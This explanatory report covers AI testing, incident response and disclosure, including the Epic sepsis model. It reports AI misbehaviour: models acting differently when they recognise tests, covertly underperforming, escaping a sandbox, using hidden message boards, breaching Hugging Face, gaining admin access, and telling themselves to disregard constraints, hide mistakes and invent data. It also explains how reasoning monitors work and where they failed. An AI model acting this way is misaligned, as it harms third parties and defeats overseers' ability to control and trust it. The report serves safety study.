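A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the true figure. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

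Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of conversations and tasks as real use or a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for traditional tests of mathematics, programming and deception. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified apparently involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

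A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking it. In tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning 26.8% of the time that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of the time in real conversations. It never wrote this in the mathematics and programming tests, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked. The problem is therefore probably most serious for tests of whether a model will behave well.

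OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests that judge alignment from behaviour. Models can also covertly do worse work than they can, as OpenAI described in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. In tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reports. The percentages alone don't show whether the newer model was less suspicious or wrote down less of what it had worked out.

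Replaying real conversations avoids most of the signs that reveal a test, which may be its greatest advantage over older methods. But the results come from GPT-5.2 judging ordinary chats, and a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed. Several of the graders also read the model's written reasoning to check for deception, so they would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly.

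### The sepsis predictor

A test can mislead people even when the model does not detect the test. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and validated the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

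Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, and found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

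The two results differed mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

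Later work supported this explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Even a sample of 400,000, which makes random error very small, can't correct a wrong definition of success.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so it tended to be less reliable at the hospitals that needed its warnings more.

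In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have got far too many alerts or far too few.

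Some hospitals now test the model before using it. Before considering the new version for clinical use, Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing doctors the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Wong and colleagues found that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, despite the evidence against it.

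### What sampling can find

Sampling works best for failures that happen fairly often in the ways people already use a product and that a grader can recognise by reading. It can find these failures without anyone having predicted them. The sycophancy of April 2025 would have appeared in almost any large sample of conversations, although an auditor would still have had to consider the flattery a fault. Lying about tools and calculator hacking are also failures of this kind.

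An ordinary sample of conversations is unlikely to reveal rare failures, and detecting failures that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 1% of conversations are about medicines, and that a certain dangerous error occurs only in those. A million conversations about medicines without the error would put an upper limit of about 3 in 100 million on its rate across all conversations, the same limit as 100 million ordinary conversations without it. This method works much better for failures already in the risk inventory, because someone has to know which conversations to sample more heavily.

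A larger sample doesn't help with failures that depend on new abilities or new uses. Recorded conversations contain what people asked of an earlier model, with the tools it had then. Users rarely ask for what they've learned a model can't do, and they start asking once a new model can do it. OpenAI's long-running model, which worked for an hour to get out of its sandbox, is a likely example, because replaying earlier models' shorter tasks might never have given it that much time.

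## Incident response and incident reporting

Some failures will get past every test, so an organisation also needs a way to deal with them in a running system. Incident reporting lets other people learn from those failures. In October 2026, the standards organisation BSI found that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and that fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*).

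### Eight steps

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework groups incident handling into detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting. Dividing incident handling into eight steps makes it easier to find where a response went wrong. The table applies these eight steps to a firm whose AI office agent has emailed the confidential discount list to a customer.

| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
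|---|---|---|
| Signal | Records of the agent's actions, and someone or something watching them | The log shows that an email went out but omits the attachment |
| Triage (judging how serious it is) | A person who knows the agent's permissions | Support staff treat it as an ordinary misdirected email |
| Escalation | A known route to someone with authority | An analyst tells a manager, who doesn't tell the team that runs the agent |
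| Containment | A way to stop the agent, and permission to use it | Staff block the agent's mail account but leave its access to the files |
| Explanation | Intact records and time to study them | Staff reinstall the agent and erase its logs |
| Correction | A change that deals with the cause | The firm blocks that one customer's address |
| Regression test (checking that the failure doesn't return) | The original situation and many variations on it | Staff resend the customer's email, see a refusal and stop there |
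| Disclosure | A rule about whom to tell and by when | Other firms that use the same agent never hear about it |

Some of these steps conflict. Staff usually have to contain a failure before they understand it, and the quickest way is often to delete everything and start again, which destroys the records they need to explain it. They can copy the records first, but people dealing with an outage easily forget to.

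Signals are also hard to get because many users never report a bad experience. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, then look for something the model did to cause it. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. This helps staff decide what to read first, but it would have done little to catch GPT-4o's flattery, because many users enjoyed it.

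A monitor that watches an agent's actions can raise an alert sooner. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The monitor doesn't approve each action before it runs, so some damage may happen before it intervenes. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

Some failures happen too fast for any response to stop them. Mills reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. To protect the data, someone would have had to limit the agent's permissions beforehand or keep a backup that it couldn't reach.

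### Late May to 21 July 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives an unusually full account of its response, including its mistakes.

The first signal came in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an internal service, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI has not said whom that team told. The leaders who handled the next stage of the incident did not know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered.

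On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took the service down. Staff opened a security incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This was a sensible response to an unreliable server with a security hole. But the rebuild wiped the agents' messages before the people in charge understood what they meant, and OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and had regained access to the internet.

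The oversight by the staff who did the repair is understandable, because overloaded servers usually have ordinary causes and few engineers would think to look for conversations between AI agents in a service for installing software. However, a colleague who remembered the observations from May could have told them to look. OpenAI had both pieces of evidence, but it seems that no one person knew of both. The company now says that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

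The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the disclosure that day, still unaware that its own models were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Hugging Face had trouble at the explanation step for a different reason. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere, so its staff wanted an AI model to help read the logs. According to Tom's Hardware, they tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Blocked by a safeguard meant to stop attackers, the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, instead. Organisations would do well to check in advance whether their tools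 will work on such material.

On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff began stopping the tests and investigating. Willison writes that the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found, and learned that it had already done so. They realised they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

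Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose models had broken in. For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know the models were its own. Better triage in May or July would have helped a great deal, but a stricter disclosure deadline would hardly have helped, because staff told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection.

### Monitors that did not cover the tests

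OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

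Even a simple monitor reading the agents' reasoning would probably have noticed that something was wrong. The agents often wrote down their doubts, and one described what it was doing as "arguably unauthorized". Some refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical.

OpenAI's estimate is still somewhat generous because it applies to the system the company had in late August, after the investigation. By then, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and the tests continued after people at OpenAI saw related behaviour in May.

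The gap in coverage affected these tests, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see what they were capable of. This was reasonable, but a model with fewer safeguards needs closer monitoring than one in ordinary use. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule also covers any other work with tools.

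### The 30-minute rule and two pauses

After an alert, OpenAI's monitors now page researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule reverses the usual burden of proof by making uncertainty a reason to stop. In early July, someone who wanted to keep the tests stopped would have needed a good argument, and nobody yet understood enough to make one. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and responders who get too many false alarms may start dismissing alerts quickly to avoid a pause. OpenAI could check for this by recording how often staff cleared an alert that later turned out to be real.

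Half an hour seems short enough for an attack like the one in July. If the agents' 17,600 actions were spread evenly over four days, they would have taken about 90 in half an hour, most of them failures. They needed almost 13 hours to gain administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's servers. But the rule applies only after a monitor raises a severe alert. It would not have helped in the weeks between the first signal and the outage unless a monitor had been running and had rated the early messages as severe. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down activity without waiting for a person.

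In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause affected Astra and lasted two weeks, while a larger run for a future model stayed on hold as staff added safeguards, according to the newsletter thezvi. It quotes Sam Altman saying that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and have red teams attack them, and it moved staff to security and alignment work.

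A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept delays and costs when they think a problem is serious enough. The August repairs seem to have been incomplete, since a model got some access to the internet again about a month later. But the second event seems to have been much smaller, and this time OpenAI stopped the work before it led to a break-in at another company.

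### Whether a repair covers the next incident

After an incident, developers usually replay it to check their fixes. OpenAI ran its improved monitors on the records of the July incident and found them very effective. It also ran auto-review, a system that checks agents' actions in its released products, on the same records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These tests show that the new safeguards work on the case OpenAI had studied most closely, but like its replays after the NanoGPT case, they are much weaker evidence of how the safeguards will perform in the next incident.

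OpenAI's first repair had already proved too narrow. On 5 July, staff closed the route they knew about, but within days the agents found other ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. The repaired service could easily have passed a test that repeated the agents' earlier steps.

A fix is more likely to generalise if it addresses the cause of the behaviour. The agents were working on a set of 898 hacking problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that couldn't find an answer rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get one. OpenAI is therefore training its models to recognise when a task is broken or impossible, and then to ask for help or stop.

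A good test of that training would be very different from the original incident. Testers might ask an office agent to summarise a report that doesn't exist, or give it a spreadsheet with the crucial column missing. OpenAI has since disclosed a similar case in which a model that couldn't find a company's earnings used a leaked access key to look for them and eventually made the figures up. Replaying the Hugging Face incident would not expose this failure, even though a similar habit may have caused both.

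OpenAI also measured how often models in the hacking tests tried to attack its infrastructure under different conditions. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the released ChatGPT. This is encouraging for released products because it measures new behaviour instead of replaying old records. But the models were still working on the same hacking problems, and the typical fall may be smaller.

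Developers could get stronger evidence that a monitor works by adjusting it on one set of incidents and testing it on another. OpenAI now has several incidents it could use this way. For example, it could build a monitor from the Hugging Face records and check whether the monitor, without further changes, also catches OpenAI's agents posting on outside websites. That would be a much harder test. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the Hugging Face one.

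### The German wiki

The public learned about that other behaviour from outside researchers. On 4 September 2026 a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Thomas Larsen, used the wiki's edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. The agents had posted under more than 3,700 names and used the wiki to share answers to timed research tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own.

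The first post went up on 24 May, about when the team inside OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages on the internal service. A moderator spotted the posts in June and began deleting them, and the agents put up backup pages. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network visited the site, apparently reading it as a person would. The posts stopped a day later. Somebody at OpenAI therefore probably knew about the activity almost eleven weeks before the public did.

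OpenAI says that it had classified the episode as research. It had usually reported misalignment in research publications, while it treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. Classifying the episode as research was defensible given the damage, because spam on a nearly abandoned wiki harms few people. But the wiki posts were also evidence of how the models behaved. The engineers who rebuilt the internal service in July were dealing with agents that communicated without permission, about two weeks after other agents had stopped doing the same in public. Knowing about the wiki posts would have given the engineers a strong reason to read the messages before deleting them.

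OpenAI may also have had less innocent reasons for its silence. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, but that does not address whether leaders kept the wiki hidden.

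### OpenAI's disclosure rules

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of misbehaviour. All six cases involved unreleased models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). In one, a model added instructions to its own working notes, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected notes. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself instructions during training to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

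OpenAI said it had observed these behaviours over the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025. The new rules are meant to make disclosure much faster. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks. The company promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice before they finish.

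The slowest track is for complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, so the fixed deadlines apply mainly to cases that stay inside OpenAI. The delay is understandable, since publishing details of a security hole before its owner has fixed it would help attackers. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts would probably have gone on the slowest track.

OpenAI also decides which cases qualify. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the matter to senior leaders, but senior leaders were the subject of Reuters' report about the wiki. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction. That seems right. Six specific reports are much more useful to other developers than a general statement that models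 sometimes misbehave, and outsiders can now complain if OpenAI misses its own deadlines, though only for cases they have heard about.

Disclosure by one company can quickly improve detection at others. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that, after the Hugging Face incident, other AI developers looked for similar events and found some they had neither noticed nor disclosed. Later in July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News. Companies apparently already had records of these failures but needed a reason to search them.

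### Public databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer and research project, catalogues what its editors call harm events to individuals and society (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Its entry for the Hugging Face case, number 1604, collects 12 reports and describes OpenAI's role as alleged. The database has since reached number 1697, which concerns a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*).

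The range of cases is useful to a firm drawing up a risk inventory, but less useful for estimating how often anything goes wrong. The database contains only failures that became public, and nobody knows how many did not. Nobody counts the times that similar systems worked properly, either, so a rise in reports could mean more failures, more AI use or more journalists writing about AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated tracker that was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Automation can collect far more reports than volunteers can, but it still misses failures that no one has published.

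*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found too little reporting by AI developers and users. Underreporting leaves gaps in incident databases, as the wiki incident shows. Anyone could have read the posts, but a database that relies on published reports would have had nothing to record before September.

### What the law requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident it defines involve actual deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

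State officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Most of the categories of reportable incident require that someone was hurt, and nobody was. A law that applies mainly after someone has been hurt will miss many of the incidents that developers could learn from with the least harm.

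OpenAI notified the European authorities. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for reporting serious harm, The Next Web reports. OpenAI had said that neither it nor the rest of the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and The Next Web objects that the Code was one. Both are partly right, because the Code clearly covers a break-in at another company, but it is doubtful whether posting answers on a dormant wiki counts as a serious incident of any kind.

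The Code's deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident. This is fair to a company that couldn't have known earlier, but it is hard to say when a large organisation becomes aware. If a research team sees a model misbehave in May and the managers responsible for reporting find out in July, the company could argue that it became aware in July. Unless regulators count what junior staff knew, the deadlines do little to encourage quick escalation.

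The EU also doesn't require an independent investigation, or routine sharing of developers' lessons with the rest of the industry. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated the alignment side of the Hugging Face incident and published a report. Kara writes that such voluntary investigations found specific lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

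GovAI recommends that the rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that serious cases get an independent investigation. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. A duty to copy an affected system before rebuilding it would have preserved the agents' messages on 5 July, even if nobody had yet understood them.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls for mandatory reporting to an independent body, such as a government agency or professional association. Responding to new rules in New York State, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should extend beyond the largest developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No single company monitors a model that anyone can download and run, so the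 first report may have to come from a victim.

### The aviation comparison

Aviation has long had a way to learn from failures that hurt no one. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

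The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes identifying details, adds reports to a public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

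AI developers have no equivalent of NASA, a technically expert recipient of incident reports that has no power to punish them. An OpenAI employee who flags a case under the new framework reports it to OpenAI itself, and the European AI Office can fine the companies that report to it. The nonprofit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially share AI incidents, but it concentrates on malicious acts such as tampering with models and cloning voices, so it is poorly suited to cases where a model misbehaves without an attacker.

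Developers also lack protection for early and candid reports. A company that admits to a near miss may be giving evidence to a regulator or to someone who wants to sue it, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend silence. GovAI suggests that governments try safe harbours, which would shield a company from some penalties if it reports promptly. It is hard to write a safe harbour that rewards honesty without excusing carelessness. Aviation does this partly by excluding deliberate violations from protection, but it is often unclear whether a company that trained a model to be persistent should have expected what the model did.

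Near misses are also easier to recognise in aviation, because pilots know how far apart two aircraft should be. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether an AI agent's behaviour counts as a near miss, such as when it leaves itself a note or tries to access something and is blocked. Aviation investigators can usually rely on flight recorders as well, whereas an AI developer may keep few records of what an agent did, or may erase them during a repair, as happened on 5 July.

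Better rules could change some of this, but anonymity may be harder to copy. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so it can easily hide one crew among them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a report about an unreleased model that worked for days to escape its sandbox would probably identify the company even with every name removed. A similar system for AI would have to depend more on legal protection than on anonymity.

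## The argument that repeated release and repair is enough

Airlines became very safe without anyone foreseeing every way an aircraft could crash. People flew, investigated what went wrong, and changed the aircraft, the training and the rules. Iterative deployment applies the same idea to AI. A developer releases systems in steps and uses what goes wrong in each step to improve the next. If this works well enough, gaps in risk inventories and tests matter much less, because ordinary use will reveal the risks they missed.

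### Five premises

At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Failures become visible. When a system misbehaves in use, someone notices and recognises it as a failure.
2. Early failures are small enough to recover from.
3. Lessons carry over. What developers learn from one system still applies to the next, more capable one.
4. Repair keeps pace with change. Fixes reach users before new abilities or new uses make the fault much more dangerous.
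5. Developers have reason to repair, because faults cost them customers, money or reputation.

Suppose an office agent emails a firm's discount list to a customer. The sales team soon hears about it, and the loss is modest. The developer didn't predict the leak, but it wants to keep the firm's business, so it trains the agent to check before sending confidential files. The next version, which also handles payroll, keeps the same caution.

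The obvious alternative, requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, could delay useful systems indefinitely if applied strictly. No practical test can rule out rare failures, and nobody can observe how millions of people use a product before it is released. The developer would also learn little during the delay.

But the argument works only if all five premises hold for the same failure. Noticing a failure doesn't help if nobody can undo it, and even an easily reversed failure can do great damage if it goes unnoticed for years.

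### The defenders

OpenAI explained its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

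In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. Much of the dispute over iteration is likewise about the premises more than about what follows from them.

OpenAI defended iterative deployment again in July 2026, after its long-running model got out of its sandbox. The company argued that tests will never exactly match real use, so developers also need limited, monitored release and the ability to pause. This is a more cautious case than the one from 2025. The model's users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company could withdraw it from all of them at once.

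The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the premise about pace in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which describes AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that AI methods improve faster than people can build applications with them, and that adoption is slower still. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. If AI spreads at a similar speed, people will have decades to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy on catastrophic risks to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

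Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, considers detection more important than prevention. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, written in a personal capacity, he argues for many layers of defence. He recalls a former colleague saying that a house escapes burglary "not because you have a lock, but because you have an alarm". Someone who wants dangerous help needs to get past a model's refusal only once, but if their requests are also monitored, they have to escape notice every time. If a monitor recognises only 5% of dangerous requests, a person who needs to make 60 has about a 95% chance of being caught at least once. That figure assumes each request has an independent chance of being caught, so it is too optimistic if the person has found a disguise that works and keeps using it.

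Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes running much of the loop before release. The developer trains a model, then searches it for signs of misalignment with several methods at once, such as red-teaming and examining its internal workings. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. It releases a model only when the signs have stopped, and keeps monitoring after release in case the earlier checks missed something. Anthropic hypothesizes that this will usually succeed after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that passes will very probably be aligned.

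None of these defenders claims that release and repair is enough for every system. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation where AI has serious consequences, Barak denies that safety will take care of itself, and Anthropic's plan covers systems at around the level of human experts. Much of what they recommend would therefore still stand even if the five-premise argument failed.

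### What the airline record supports

People made commercial aviation safe partly by trial and error, and its safety record is well measured. Barak puts the modern rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Over 50 years, deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres fell roughly a hundredfold, or about 9% a year on average.

Aviation fits the five premises unusually well. A crash is hard to overlook, and even a terrible one leaves the rest of the world able to investigate. A new airliner obeys the same physics as the last and takes years to design. Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes. Aviation's safety record is good evidence that trial and error can work under these conditions, but the improvement took decades, and many passengers died during that time.

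Barak uses the figures mainly as a warning. AI developers don't have 50 years, and a decade of progress in AI may be like going from bicycles to spaceships. Aviation engineers can judge most flights by whether the plane landed safely, but a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, so developers have no single failure rate to reduce.

### When repair hides the problem

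The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that repair can make failures harder to see. In the main analogy, a software executive worries about errors and pays developers for any change that reduces error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have the same problems as before, and the product probably gets worse over time because nobody can see what needs fixing.

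Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's outputs supply the reward, works in much the same way. It removes some faults the judges notice, but it also rewards any fault they mistake for success. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, which made it look to a human observer as though it had a grip. The system didn't need any intention to deceive, because the training rewarded whatever fooled the observer.

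GPT-4o's flattery partly supports Wentworth's argument, since users' approval had shaped both the training and the decision to release the model. But the public soon noticed the flattery, because people judged the answers by standards other than a thumbs-up. So even if training hides a fault on one measure, the fault can still be obvious on another.

Wentworth's post distinguishes worlds where iteration works, in which people probably survive advanced AI, from worlds where it fails, and urges researchers to concentrate on the second kind. A commenter called this a false dichotomy because iteration can work to different degrees. The commenter argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that its net effect might be enough for people to survive if developers don't overuse it.

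Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible faults anyway. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and staff collect the bad examples and train the model to avoid them. On this view, extra safety research on RLHF would add nothing, even if RLHF works. This is a reasonable defence of advice about what to study, but it doesn't show that iteration fails in deployment. Wentworth even concedes that companies will repair a large class of faults in the ordinary course of business.

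Wentworth also puts the probability that iteration will fail to align AGI at close to 1. The examples don't support a number that high, because they show ways the loop can break but not how often it will, or whether developers could find a way to see the hidden part.

OpenAI has tried to keep at least one measure reliable. Its o1-preview model wrote out a chain of reasoning that users couldn't see. 华侨网's *很不幸，我们造出了"异星心智"* (2026), which introduces a Chinese translation of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that OpenAI hid the reasoning mainly to avoid "supervision pressure". A model whose reasoning is supervised during training might learn to keep misaligned thoughts out of it. In Wentworth's analogy, this is like watching the dashboard but not paying anyone for what it displays. The drawback is that developers who see a bad thought in the reasoning have to correct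 its cause in some way other than supervising the reasoning.

### Retraining until the tests pass

Anthropic acknowledges that its own loop puts some selection pressure on the tests. If a developer retrains a model repeatedly until it passes every test, the model may be aligned, or it may have faults that the tests miss.

A simplified calculation shows when to worry. Let *g* be the chance that one round of training produces an aligned model, and *m* the chance that the tests miss a misaligned one. Assume that aligned models always pass and that the developer repeats the process until something passes. The chance that the passing model is misaligned is then:

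(1 − g)m / [g + (1 − g)m]

If each test misses 1 in 10 misaligned models and the misses are independent, two tests together miss 1 in 100 and six miss 1 in a million.

| Chance that a round of training produces an aligned model | Chance that the passing model is misaligned, with two tests | With six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | About 1% | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 50% | About 1 in 10,000 |

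In the worst case in the table, the developer would typically need about 50 rounds to get any model through, so a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the eventual success. Anthropic's own estimates follow the same pattern. It thinks a developer might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm if the tests are excellent and varied, but a handful of rounds could lead to failure with only two or three tests and some bad luck.

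The calculation favors the tests by treating each round as independent. Developers change the training in response to what the tests found, so later models may become better at getting past those tests in particular. Six tests that all depend on a model's written reasoning would also tend to miss the same models.

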